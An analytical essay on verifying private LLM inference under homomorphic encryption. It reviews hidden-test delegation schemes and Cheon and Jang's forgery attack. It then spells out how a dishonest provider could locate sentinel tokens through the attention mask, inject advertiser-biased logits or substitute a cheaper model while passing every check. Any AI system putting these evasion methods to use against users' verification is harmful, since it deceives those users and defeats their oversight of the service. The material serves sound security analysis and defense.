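In *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010) replaced the garbled circuit with a hidden test much more like a sentinel. They built up to it through four schemes, Del1 to Del4.

Del1 covers an artificially easy case, in which the real input *x* is random and the provider doesn't know *x* in advance. Before *x* arrives, the user draws a test input *r* from the same distribution and computes *F*(*r*), where *F* is the function being outsourced. The user then sends *x* and *r* in random order and asks the provider to compute *F* on both. If the answer for *r* is right, the user accepts the answer for *x*.

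To cheat successfully, the provider has to get *x* wrong and *r* right. But the two inputs come from the same distribution and arrive in random order, so the provider is as likely to get only *r* wrong as to get only *x* wrong. These outcomes can't both happen, so each has a probability of at most 1/2. The soundness error is therefore 1/2, however much computing power the provider has. The formula for sentinels, *N*/(*N* + *K*), gives the same answer for one real token and one sentinel.

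A provider can easily tell a question about tax law from random text, so Del2 uses FHE to make real and test inputs look alike. The user encrypts the real input and, as the test, a string of zeros. Encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts, and no feasible computation can distinguish encrypted zeros from an encrypted question. The user runs *F* on the encrypted zeros in advance and stores the resulting ciphertext. Chung and colleagues require the encrypted computation to be deterministic, so an honest provider will return the same ciphertext for the test, bit for bit. The user sends both ciphertexts in random order, compares the returned test ciphertext with the stored one, and decrypts the other to get the answer.

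The test can safely be public knowledge, because even a provider that knows it consists of zeros can't tell which ciphertext contains them. The sentinel check, by contrast, needs thousands of random sequences, because a provider that knew the sentinels could encrypt the right logits itself and guess the positions.

Del3 reduces the error by repetition. The user sends *t* tests and *t* separately encrypted copies of the real input, all shuffled together, then checks that every test ciphertext matches its stored value and that the *t* real answers agree. Spoiling only some of the real copies makes the answers disagree, so to escape detection a cheating provider has to spoil all *t* of them and none of the tests. Its chance of picking exactly those copies is 1/C(2*t*, *t*), plus a negligible amount for the possibility of breaking the encryption. That is 1 in 252 with five tests and 1 in 184,756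 with ten.

This result is far better than the sentinel check's 97% because Del3 repeats the real input as well as adding tests. The sentinel check includes each real token only once, so there is no second copy to compare with an altered one. But repeating the input takes much more computation. With ten tests, the provider has to do 20 encrypted computations for each answer, which would take about three hours per token at the 544 seconds per token that Kanpak and Unat measured for GPT-2 small. Three sentinels in a 100-token prompt add only about 3% to the work.

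The user can use the tests in Del3 only once, because a provider that saw the same test ciphertexts in two requests could recognise them and do only those computations honestly. Del4 avoids this by encrypting the whole message again, tests and real copies together, under a new key for each request. The provider then does the encrypted computation inside this second layer of encryption, so it never sees the test ciphertexts. Gennaro and colleagues used the same technique to make a garbled circuit reusable.

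Del4 is sound for as many inputs as the user likes, with negligible error, but it is not practical for language models. *LLM-Redactor* puts the slowdown from a single layer of encryption at 10,000 times or more. Slowdowns from nested layers multiply, so two layers would make the computation at least 100 million times slower. The user also has to run the encrypted computation *t* times in advance, which takes more work than running the model unencrypted. Chung and colleagues give a fifth scheme, Del5, that outsources this preparation too, but it needs a general-purpose proof system to check that the provider did the preparation correctly.

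### The proof that hidden tests work

The argument for Del2, which Chung and colleagues call Lemma 11, covers every feasible strategy. It compares two situations. In the real one, the provider receives encrypted zeros (the test) and an encrypted question (the real input), in random order. In the imaginary one, the provider receives encrypted zeros twice, and the user secretly labels one of them "real".

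In the imaginary situation, the two ciphertexts come from the same distribution, so the argument for Del1 applies. The provider spoils the "real" one and not the other at most half the time.

Suppose that in the real situation, some provider spoiled only the real input 70% of the time. Anyone could then use that provider to break the encryption. Given a mystery ciphertext that contains either the question or zeros, an attacker would encrypt some zeros, shuffle the two ciphertexts, hand them to the provider and check whether it spoiled only the mystery ciphertext. Over many trials, this would happen at most 50% of the time if the mystery ciphertexts contained zeros, and 70% of the time if they contained the question. But good encryption makes it infeasible to tell the two cases apart, so no feasible provider can spoil only the real input noticeably more than half the time.

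The attacker in this argument has to find out, without the decryption key, whether the provider spoiled a ciphertext. In Del2 the attacker can do this by running *F* on both ciphertexts, as an honest provider would, and comparing the results with what the provider returned. Any difference counts as cheating, even if the altered ciphertext would still decrypt to the right answer. Chung and colleagues point this out in a remark within the proof, and add that the encryption must therefore withstand an attacker who has enough time to compute *F*.

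### Why the proof does not cover sentinels

The sentinel check lacks this step. In Pal and colleagues' scheme, the user decrypts the logits first and then compares them with stored, unencrypted values. A provider cheats successfully if the sentinels' logits decrypt to the right numbers and the real tokens' logits do not. The attacker in the proof would have to decrypt the logits to find out whether that happened, which requires the key that the attacker is trying to do without.

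Running the honest computation and comparing ciphertexts doesn't help, because many different ciphertexts decrypt to the same logits. A provider could change the ciphertext in every column so that the sentinels still decrypt correctly but the real tokens do not. In Del2 the user would catch this because the test ciphertext would no longer match the stored one, but the sentinel check would accept it. The provider would still have to find such a change to mount an attack, but the proof doesn't rule that out. Pal and colleagues argue only against particular strategies, such as guessing, skipping columns and substituting similar models, and offer no theorem that covers the rest.

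Part of the proof carries over to a provider that picks some columns to run through the genuine model, runs the others through something cheaper, and does nothing more elaborate with the ciphertexts. Anyone watching the provider's computer could list the skipped columns without needing the key. If that list tended to avoid the sentinels, it would reveal something about the encrypted prompt, which the encryption rules out. So, by the reasoning of Lemma 11, the odds in the table above apply to every provider of this type. Pal and colleagues don't state this argument, but it justifies their counting. It also covers a provider that runs a smaller model on everything, which is the most obvious way to save money.

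The user could, in principle, compare ciphertexts instead, but each stored ciphertext belongs to a particular encryption key, so every user would have to build a personal cache by running the model under encryption. The tests would also have to be separate requests, because when sentinels share a prompt with real tokens and the encryption packs them together, the returned ciphertext depends on the whole prompt and the user can't predict it. SMPC has no fixed ciphertext to store, because the servers' shares are random each time.

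The sentinel check takes little computation because it compares decrypted values, so one public cache of ordinary logits can serve every user, under any key and any kind of encryption. Comparing decrypted values also lets the user allow for rounding. This matters because CKKS, the FHE scheme that Pal and colleagues describe as widely used, works with approximate numbers, whereas Chung and colleagues assume encryption that always decrypts to exactly the right result. Pal and colleagues gave up the proof for these advantages, although they don't present this as a trade.

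### What a provider learns from a rejection

Chung and colleagues warn that even Del4's proof holds only until the provider learns that the user has rejected an answer. After that, the user must prepare new tests from scratch to keep the guarantee.

The user's decision to accept or reject a reply depends on the secret tests, so it can leak them to the provider. Del4 hides the test ciphertexts under a second layer of encryption, but the provider can still compute on them. It could, for example, arrange to spoil its reply only if the first bit of the first test is a 1, then learn that bit from whether the user rejects the reply. After enough such trials, the provider would know every bit of the tests. It could then set up the encrypted computation to answer those tests correctly in later requests and give false answers to everything else.

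Cryptographers call this a selective-failure attack. In *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees*, Gordon, Katz and colleagues (2015) write that it completely breaks Gennaro and colleagues' scheme unless the user repeats the computationally intensive preparation after every failure. They know of no simple fix, and the schemes that resist the attack work quite differently. One such scheme, from Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein's *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (2011), needs a new and rather strong cryptographic assumption.

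The sentinel check is less vulnerable because its cache is public and the user draws a new sequence and new positions for every pass. A rejection therefore mostly gives the provider information about a test that the user will never repeat. A user who keeps reusing a private batch of cache entries has a lasting secret, but can replace it after a failure by downloading a new batch. In Del4, replacing the secret requires running the encrypted function again.

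Leaking the prompt is a more serious concern. Under FHE, a provider could use the same trick to spoil its reply only if, say, the first bit of the first token's number is 1. The user's reaction would then reveal that bit. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any token. A user who kept resubmitting the same prompt after each failure would reveal one token every 17 attempts. New encryption keys would not help, because the condition depends on the prompt's contents, not on the ciphertext. Adding a check to a private service can therefore make it less private, a risk that Pal and colleagues don't discuss.

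Users reveal that they have rejected a reply when, for example, they complain, ask for a refund or stop sending requests partway through it. To keep a rejection secret, the user would have to carry on as though nothing had happened and pay for worthless replies. Secrecy therefore conflicts with the simplest deterrent, withholding payment for failed passes, since the provider would see which ones the user had refused to pay for.

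Checking in batches is a reasonable compromise. If the user waits until the end of a reply to check all the sentinels, the provider gets one yes-or-no answer per reply instead of one per word. Settling the bill once a month would reveal even less.

Choi and colleagues suggest that a user stop dealing with a server after one faulty response. This keeps the leak very small, but it penalizes honest providers when their hardware or network connections fail. Chung and colleagues designed a version of Del5 for such cases. The user keeps several sets of tests in reserve and prepares new ones in the background, so that an occasional fault doesn't interrupt the service. If the provider is cheating, they too advise moving to another one. A user of the sentinel check who does so should be cautious about resending the same prompt, because the second provider can build on what the first learned if the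 two share information.

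## Attacks that use the hidden tests without seeing them

A provider that computes on ciphertexts might find a change that corrupts the real answer but leaves the test results intact. Chung and colleagues could rule this out because their user compares ciphertexts, but the sentinel check compares decrypted values. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, found such changes for two published schemes that also decrypt before comparing. In their attack on hidden test positions, the server computes the positions under encryption and uses them in encrypted form, so it never learns where the tests are.

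### Copies mixed with challenges

VERITAS is a software library for checking computations on encrypted data. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) describes its two ways of hiding tests, replication encoding and polynomial encoding.

Replication encoding uses ciphertexts that can each hold many numbers in separate "slots", with every operation acting on all the slots at once. The user spreads each number over λ slots, where λ sets the level of security. The user secretly chooses half of these slots to hold random challenge values and fills the other half with copies of the real number. Before checking the reply, the user (or a helper who doesn't collude with the server) computes the right answers for the challenges.

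In an example with four slots, the user's real input is 7, and the challenges are 4 and 9 in slots 2 and 3. The user encrypts (7, 4, 9, 7) and asks the server to compute *f*(*x*) = *x*² + 1. An honest server returns an encryption of (50, 17, 82, 50). The user decrypts it, checks that slots 2 and 3 hold 17 and 82 and that slots 1 and 4 match, and accepts 50 as the answer.

A server that guesses must alter both copies and leave both challenges unchanged, so its chance of success is one in C(4, 2) = 6. With the 64 slots in Chatel and colleagues' case studies, the chance is about one in 1.8 × 10^18. The copies serve the same purpose as the repeated inputs in Chung and colleagues' Del3.

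The method can also take very little extra computation. In one case study, a server takes 13 seconds to classify handwritten digits under encryption with a small neural network. Replication encoding adds almost nothing to that time because the ciphertexts have empty slots. The overhead is much larger when the data already fill the ciphertexts. For a file of 32,768 genetic markers, the upload grows from 6.3 to 404 megabytes.

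### A secret point on a line

Polynomial encoding needs fewer challenges. The user picks a secret number α and a random challenge *r*, then encodes the message *m* as a straight line that passes through *m* at zero and through *r* at α:

*P*(*X*) = *m* + ((*r* − *m*)/α) × *X*

All arithmetic is modulo a prime *t*, so numbers wrap around at *t*. The user encrypts the line's two coefficients, and the server applies *f* to the whole line, which gives a new polynomial. Its value at zero is the answer, *f*(*m*), and its value at α should be *f*(*r*), which the user has computed in advance.

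For example, let *t* = 11, *m* = 7, *r* = 5 and α = 2. The line is 7 + 10*X*. If the server squares it, the result is 5 + 8*X* + *X*². Its value is 5 at *X* = 0, which is 7² modulo 11, and 3 at *X* = 2, which is 5² modulo 11, so the user accepts.

Each multiplication raises the polynomial's degree, and the server must compute and send a ciphertext for every coefficient. Chatel and colleagues offer an optional step, re-quadratization, in which the user helps shrink the polynomial during the computation. The server sends the two highest coefficients, and the user decrypts them, folds them into the lower ones with random masks, and sends back fresh encryptions. In a search of an encrypted list of web domains, this cuts the server's time from 2,500 seconds to 120.

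### Check points for a keyed function

The other scheme that Cheon and Jang attacked is an oblivious pseudorandom function, which Albrecht and colleagues presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024. The server holds a secret key and the user holds an input. The user gets a random-looking number that depends on both, and the server does not learn the input. Such functions can help strengthen passwords, among other things, but only if the server uses the same key every time.

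To check this, the user needs check points, which are inputs whose correct outputs the user already knows. The user encrypts several copies of the real input along with the check points and sends them all in shuffled order. The user accepts the answer if every check point comes back correct and all the copies give the same result.

Albrecht and colleagues knew that a server might try to tell copies from check points under encryption. They gave a heuristic argument, rather than a proof, that a circuit for doing so would need too many multiplications in a row for the encryption to handle.

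### Marking the tests under encryption

Cheon and Jang's attack on replication encoding and on Albrecht and colleagues' scheme extracts the secret locations in encrypted form. Suppose the server has an encrypted vector *z* with a one in each test slot and a zero in each copy slot. It can then combine the true function *f* with any other function *g*:

returned value = *z* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *z*) × *g*(*x*)

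In the four-slot example, with *g*(*x*) = 2*x*, the server computes the following without being able to read any of it:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents, *x*** | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| **True function, *f*(*x*)** | 50 | 17 | 82 | 50 |
| **False function, *g*(*x*)** | 14 | 8 | 18 | 14 |
| **Mark, *z*** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Returned value** | 14 | 17 | 82 | 14 |

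The challenges are right and the copies agree, so the user accepts 14 instead of 50.

The copies give themselves away because they are equal. One way to compute the marks uses Fermat's little theorem, by which any non-zero number raised to the power *t* − 1 equals 1 modulo the prime *t*. Zero stays zero. The server can therefore subtract every other slot from slot *i*, multiply the differences together, and raise the product to that power:

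*z*ᵢ = (product of *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ over all other slots *j*)^(*t* − 1)

For slot 1, the differences are 3, −2 and 0, so the product is zero and the mark is 0. For slot 2, they are −3, −5 and −3, and the mark is 1.

The case studies use primes of about 56 bits, so computing the power in this calculation takes at least 55 squarings in a row. The deepest computation Chatel and colleagues benchmark has seven multiplications in a row. The server therefore needs FHE with bootstrapping, as well as the right keys to line up the slots for comparison. Under FHE, Cheon and Jang's forgery succeeds with probability 1 in linear time.

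They report the same result for polynomial encoding, where the attack exploits the encoding's structure. The small example above shows this kind of weakness. By Fermat's theorem, 1 − *X*¹⁰ is zero modulo 11 at every possible α from 1 to 10, but it equals 1 at zero. A server that adds it to the result changes the answer from 5 to 6 and passes the check, whatever α is. With a 56-bit prime, the same method needs a polynomial with so many coefficients that the user would reject it. Cheon and Jang's forgery also gives the right values wherever the user checks, but it takes only linear time.

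Cheon and Jang find that parameters meant to give Albrecht and colleagues' scheme 80 bits of security give it at most 10. A successful attack was therefore meant to take about 2⁸⁰ units of work, or roughly a trillion trillion, but takes at most about a thousand. This is strong evidence against relying on limited depth alone, because the designers had foreseen this type of attack and still greatly overestimated its difficulty.

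VERITAS also fails under its own, fairly mild assumptions about the server. Chatel and colleagues consider a "malicious-but-rational" server, which cheats only if it is almost certain not to be caught. It cannot ask anyone to decrypt a message, and it never finds out whether the user accepted a reply. To hide whether replies are accepted, they assume that the user sends a constant number of requests at regular intervals, some of them dummies. This would stop the leaks from rejected replies that affect Del4, but Cheon and Jang's attack works without feedback. Their forgery also always passes the check, so the risk of being caught would not deter even a very cautious server.

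Chatel and colleagues' first theorem is that any feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of success. Their proof outline relies on the server being unable to distinguish copies from challenges. The server can't distinguish them, but an attacker doesn't need to if it can make the encrypted computation do so.

### Responses and later work

The VERITAS team does not seem to have published a reply. Knabenhans's web page for the conference version, *VERITAS* (2024), has the original abstract and no mention of the attack.

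At least one later paper uses the same idea without mentioning the attack. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (Schlor and Allgöwer, 2026) considers a machine whose controller runs on an untrusted cloud server. A sensor sends the server encrypted copies of each measurement, mixed with "challenges", artificial sine waves whose correct response is easy to calculate. For *a* copies and *b* challenges, Schlor and Allgöwer put the server's chance of altering the real signals but none of the challenges at 1 in C(*a* + *b*, *a*). With equal numbers of each, the odds are the same as in Del3.

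Those odds apply only to guessing. The system may be safe in practice if it runs without bootstrapping, because the server would then lack the depth for long calculations. It looks vulnerable with bootstrapping, because the order of the signals stays fixed for many time steps. A server could spend hours computing the encrypted marks once and then reuse them at every step.

Aranha, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) say that earlier oblivious pseudorandom functions based on the same type of assumption as Albrecht and colleagues' are secure only if servers and users follow the rules. They use techniques from secure two-party computation to build versions that withstand cheating.

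### The attention mask gives away the sentinels

Pal and colleagues cite neither VERITAS nor Cheon and Jang. They call combining their protocols with FHE the "most straightforward" of the three combinations they consider, and write that their analysis shows the protocols can detect whether the single provider is honest. But they don't analyze a provider that computes the sentinels' locations under encryption. The attack described below is an inference from their definition of the attention mask, and nobody appears to have tried it on a language model.

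The sentinel check has no copies for a server to compare, but it gives the provider something more convenient. The encrypted mask states which tokens may attend to which, and the sentinels form a small group of their own. Here are the sums of the ones in each token's row and column, for the six-token example used earlier:

| | The | *glacier* | cat | sat | *invoice* | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
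| **Row sum** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Column sum** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Every real token has a total of 5 and every sentinel has a total of 3. This holds in general. With *N* real tokens and *K* sentinels under the standard causal mask, the total *s*ᵢ is *N* + 1 for a real token and *K* + 1 for a sentinel. The mark is therefore

*z*ᵢ = (*N* + 1 − *s*ᵢ) / (*N* − *K*)

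which is 1 for a sentinel and 0 for a real token. The provider knows *K* from the protocol and *N* + *K* from the size of the request. It can compute *z* with additions and one multiplication by a known constant, which are among the fastest operations under FHE. Shuffling the columns doesn't help, because the totals are the same in any order.

The provider can now easily change a reply by running the genuine model on everything, then adding 20 × (1 − *z*ᵢ) to the logit of one chosen word at every position. This leaves the sentinels' logits unchanged, but at every real position, including the last, it multiplies the chosen word's odds against any other word by nearly 500 million. The user finds that all the sentinels match and picks the provider's word.

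For a 100-token reply to a 100-token prompt, the marks raise the provider's chance of passing all the checks from 12.7% to nearly 100%. The provider still can't read the prompt, so forcing the same word into every reply would soon look odd. But it could replace the fixed word with the output of a second model trained to favour an advertiser's products. It would merge the two sets of logits with Cheon and Jang's formula.

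To save money, the provider must also gather the sentinels' encrypted embeddings into *K* fixed places, run the genuine model on only those, run a cheaper model on the full prompt, and put the sentinels' genuine logits back in their original positions. To gather the sentinels in the right order, it can use the row sums, which are 1, 2 and 3 for three sentinels. Multiplying each row sum by the token's mark gives zero for every real token, and a cubic polynomial can then pick out each sentinel in turn.

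For 100 real tokens and three sentinels, the genuine model would process 3 columns instead of 103. If the cheaper model takes a tenth of the computation, the attack would take about 13% of the honest computation, plus the computation needed for merging. The saving would be smaller for small models, because FHE packs many numbers into each ciphertext and a nearly empty ciphertext takes as long to process as a full one. In GPT-2 small, each token has a vector of 768 numbers. At 32,768 numbers per ciphertext, 103 tokens need three ciphertexts and three tokens need one, so running the genuine model on the sentinels alone might take a third of the honest computation. Larger models have longer vectors, so their saving would be closer to the estimate based on columns.

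Under FHE, the mask therefore seems to expose the interactive version of the protocol to much the same attack as the offline version. Protocol 2 sends the same kind of mask, so a provider can mark the sentinels there too. To pass the check, however, the provider would also have to preserve the hidden noise in the real tokens' outputs.

Pal and colleagues advise against using Protocol 1 on its own with SMPC, so FHE is the obvious alternative, but with FHE the provider can do much better than guess.

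### Can the user block the attack?

Limiting the depth of the computation, as Albrecht and colleagues hoped to do, is unlikely to work here because a language model is itself a very deep computation. Kanpak and Unat's encrypted GPT-2 small needs 11,751 bootstraps to generate one token, so the user has to give the provider the bootstrapping keys. Even a strict limit would still allow the version of the attack that adds a fixed bonus to one word, because that doesn't require multiplying two ciphertexts.

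The extra computation is not much of an obstacle either. Merging the logits adds the most. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so the logits for 103 positions fill about 158 ciphertexts. Restoring three sentinels and blanking out the cheaper model's values at their positions takes four multiplications per ciphertext, or about 630 in total. That is small compared with thousands of bootstraps, each of which involves many multiplications. A provider that only wants to change a word needs far less computation.

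A strict tolerance is unlikely to catch this attack, even though FHE schemes for approximate numbers would give marks slightly off from 0 and 1. If a sentinel's mark were wrong by one part in a thousand, the bonus of 20 would change one of its logits by only 0.02, far below the tolerance of 15 to 20 that Pal and colleagues chose for ordinary graphics processors. An honest provider working under approximate encryption may well need a looser tolerance than theirs.

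The user could make the mask uninformative by using as many sentinels as real tokens. Both totals would be *N* + 1, and swapping the two groups would leave the pattern of the mask unchanged. This doubles the length of the input, and each cache entry for a 100-token prompt would take about 51 megabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. The provider could still use the words to tell the groups apart. Random tokens don't resemble a real prompt, so a small language model running under encryption could score both groups and mark the less plausible one as the sentinels. To prevent this, the tests would have to read like the user's own prompts. They also could not come from a short public list, since the provider could search for them under encryption. Even then, a provider that picked one of the two groups at random would pass half the time.

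Splitting the work among several servers stops a dishonest server from carrying out this attack alone, because it can corrupt its own shares but cannot compute usable marks from them. If all the servers agreed to run the altered program, however, they could compute the marks together without pooling their shares or learning the prompt.

The most reliable defense is a proof that the provider ran the prescribed computation on the ciphertexts it received. This would expose the attack even if every sentinel matched, because the extra steps are not part of the genuine model. A proof covering the whole forward pass would therefore make sentinels unnecessary. Chatel and colleagues used hidden tests because the proof systems of the time could not handle several operations that practical homomorphic encryption needs, including rotations and bootstrapping. Researchers have since made such proofs more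 practical, particularly for single operations such as multiplying a matrix by a vector, but generating them still takes the server a lot of computation on top of the encrypted inference.

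## Experiments: do logits identify a model?

The sentinel check can expose a substituted model only if its logits differ from the genuine model's by more than rounding error. Pal and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and found that the differences between models were much larger than rounding error. However, they ran every model unencrypted, and an honest provider doing private inference would probably fail the check at the tolerance they recommend.

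### What the experiments measured

For each model, Pal and colleagues drew 50,000 random three-token sequences and recorded the logits at all three positions. They call the combined logits from each sequence a fingerprint, which for Llama 3 contains 3 × 128,256 = 384,768 numbers. They compared fingerprints by L1 distance, using logits in 32-bit floating-point format (FP32).

To measure honest variation, they ran the same sequence in batches of different sizes and took the largest distance. For everything else they took the smallest distance they found, so the table shows the worst case on both sides:

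| What changed | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size only (honest) | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| Low-rank copy, rank 2,047 | 834 | 7,223 |
| Different token sequence, same model | 2,909 | 68,326 |
| 8-bit quantization | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Low-rank copy, rank 2,040 | 8,029 | 124,195 |
| Low-rank copy, rank 2,000 | 31,194 | 216,765 |
| Another model in the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

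Swapping one Llama model for another changes the average logit by at least 0.86, so the check would easily catch the most obvious fraud. Pal and colleagues also fine-tuned each model for a single step on one web text. This changed the average Llama logit by only about 0.001, but the change was still about 100 times the honest variation for that family. They don't report the size of the training step, and a smaller step would produce a smaller change.

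A low-rank copy replaces each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a copy of rank 2,047 discards one direction out of 2,048. No provider would have reason to use a copy with such a high rank, because it needs more computation than the original. A square matrix of that size has 4.2 million entries, while its two factors at rank 2,000 have 8.2 million. The factors need less computation than the square matrix only when the rank is below 1,024, and the distance would presumably be enormous at that rank.

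Pal and colleagues ran the fine-tuning, low-rank and 8-bit tests on only two models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen. They tested only alterations that were not designed to fool the check. A provider could, for example, train a small model to reproduce the 50,000 public cache entries. Matching every logit to within 0.00005 on average looks very hard for a small network, but nobody seems to have tried it.

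### Choosing the tolerance

The recommended tolerance of 15 to 20 seems too close to the largest distance measured for an honest provider, 10.91, given that the smallest for a dishonest one is 471. Pal and colleagues don't say how many runs the 10.91 comes from, and a user who checks every pass of a 1,000-token reply needs an honest provider to pass 1,000 times in a row. A tolerance of about 70 would be more than six times the largest distance for an honest provider and less than a sixth of the smallest for a dishonest one, so it would still catch every dishonest case in the table.

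The verification algorithm checks each sentinel separately, so with a tolerance of 20 it would accept a total error of up to 60 over the three positions. This makes no difference for the tested alterations, because if three errors add up to 471, at least one is 157 or more, which is above the tolerance.

Using a sum of differences creates a loophole that Pal and colleagues don't discuss. Rounding spreads a small error over the whole vocabulary, but a provider can put all the permitted error on one word. Suppose it runs the genuine Llama model and then adds 10 to the logit of a brand name at every position. Each sentinel's error rises to about 14 at most, which passes even at a tolerance of 15. At the last real token, the brand name's odds against any other word rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The provider doesn't need to know where the sentinels are. Under SMPC with additive shares,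 a single dishonest server could do this by adding 10 to its share of that logit.

The user can close the loophole by also limiting the difference at each individual logit. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared two ways of computing attention in FP32 and found that the largest logit difference averaged 0.00006, so a limit of 0.001 would be generous. They also prove that if no logit changes by more than *c*, no word or group of words can gain more than *c*/2 in probability at temperature 1. A limit of 0.001 therefore caps the gain at 0.05 percentage points.

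### Other hardware and other software

Pal and colleagues varied only the batch size, but honest providers also differ in their graphics processors, serving software and number formats. Many run models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps about 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in FP32, so rounding errors are much larger.

Wu and Xu measured these effects separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the first generated token for 500 short prompts. They report the largest difference and the Euclidean length of the list of differences (the square root of the sum of squares). Together these two numbers bound the L1 distance: it is at least the length squared divided by the largest difference, and at most the length times the square root of the vocabulary size. The last column below applies those bounds to their averages:

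| What changed | Euclidean length | L1 distance at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Attention program, FP32 | 0.0038 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| FP32 to FP16 | 2.25 | 150 to 880 |
| Serving program, BF16 | 19.7 | 1,400 to 7,700 |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, BF16 | 20.1 | 1,450 to 7,800 |
| BF16 to 8-bit weights | 74.4 | 5,600 to 29,000 |
| Attention program, BF16 | 134.7 | 8,700 to 52,500 |

The FP32 row agrees well with the honest distances of 4 to 11 that Pal and colleagues found over three positions, so they probably measured these in FP32. In BF16, changing only the batch size produces distances at least 70 times a tolerance of 20. Three-token sequences may be less noisy than Wu and Xu's prompts, which had a median of 40 tokens, but probably not 70 times less noisy.

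This also casts some doubt on the 8-bit result. Pal and colleagues compared the 8-bit models with a bfloat16 baseline, and bfloat16 noise over three positions could easily add up to several thousand, so part of the 3,499 and 8,746 may be noise that an honest provider would also produce.

Raising the tolerance to several thousand would not work for BF16. A standard "eager" attention program rounds its intermediate results to BF16, while a "fused" one keeps them in FP32. An honest provider could use either, but switching between them changes the logits more than rounding the weights to 8 bits does. Any tolerance high enough to allow the switch would also allow the rounding, so the user would have to specify the software as well as the model.

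This noise rarely changes the most likely token. In Wu and Xu's experiment, changing the batch size did so on 5 of 500 prompts. But the noise slightly changes many logits, and the check adds up all the changes. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that BF16 logits near the size of its answer scores move in steps of 0.125. At that step size, only 160 of Llama's 384,768 logits would have to move by one step to reach a tolerance of 20.

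Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran BF16 models 50 times each on three Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend 910. Variation was about the same on all four, and the logits of unlikely tokens varied about as much as those of likely ones. They found more variation in larger batches. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports less variation in the top token's probability in larger batches, so a user can't assume that testing only the smallest or largest batch size covers the rest.

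FP32 shrinks the differences between processors, but may not do so enough. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the A100, L40S and H100. The gap between the top two logits shifted by a median of 0.063 in BF16, and by 0.00002 to 0.00004 when the computation used FP32. If all of Llama's logits moved by similar amounts, a fingerprint would shift by very roughly 5 to 12 between processors, which is within the recommended tolerance but close to its limit.

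The label "FP32" can also be misleading. Cooper and colleagues note that Nvidia processors often do FP32 multiplications in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs to 10 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 has the same precision, and its row in the table above is far over the tolerance.

Pal and colleagues mention that a user could demand an exact match instead. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse makes this more realistic by fixing the order of every addition in a model's linear layers. These layers gave identical bits on all three processors. For whole models, the compared logits matched exactly at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% when one processor was an H100, because the attention program and some other parts still differed.

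### Private inference uses different arithmetic

Enclaves can use ordinary floating-point numbers, but SMPC systems usually use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a small step. Pal and colleagues' running-time tests use *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024), a two-server SMPC system designed for language models. Sigma keeps 12 binary digits after the point in all its benchmarks, so its step is 1/4,096.

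Simple arithmetic, which does not appear in either paper, shows the problem. Suppose a private system somehow computed Llama 3's logits perfectly and then rounded each one to the nearest step. The average error would be a quarter of a step:

384,768 × 1/4 × 1/4,096 ≈ 23

This error alone exceeds the tolerance of 20 when summed over three positions, as in the experiments. Sigma rounds down when it converts numbers, which doubles the average error and brings the total to about 47. The verification algorithm measures error per position, which gives about 16. That is already in the recommended tolerance range of 15 to 20, so an honest provider would be close to failing before the model itself had contributed any error.

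The model contributes far more, because Sigma rounds the weights to the same step. A weight of 0.02 is 81.92 steps, which becomes 81, an error of about 1%. BF16 rounding is never off by more than about 0.4%. The honest private model therefore rounds small weights more coarsely than the BF16 model does, and its fingerprint could plausibly be thousands away from the FP32 cache.

Sigma also approximates the functions that are slow to compute on shared data. For the activation function GeLU, it looks up a correction in a table of 256 entries and is off by up to 31 steps, or about 0.008. For the exponentials in softmax, it multiplies values from two tables and treats anything below e⁻¹⁶ as zero. Accuracy barely changes. Gupta and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B predicts the last word of a passage correctly 69.92% of the time under Sigma and 70.17% in ordinary arithmetic. But a check that allows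 an average error of 0.00005 per logit is far stricter than an accuracy benchmark. Pal and colleagues report no fingerprint distances for logits from private inference, so nobody knows how far off an honest provider's logits would be.

Building the cache in the same fixed-point arithmetic should solve the problem for Sigma. Its software can run the same program without encryption, and Gupta and colleagues state that the outputs agree bit for bit. Whole-number additions give the same result in any order, so batch size and processor type wouldn't affect the outputs. The trusted party could build the cache with the unencrypted program, and the user could set the tolerance to zero. This would catch much smaller alterations than the FP32 version and close the one-word loophole. The real tokens wouldn't interfere either, because Sigma turns a sufficiently low attention score into a weight of exactly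 zero.

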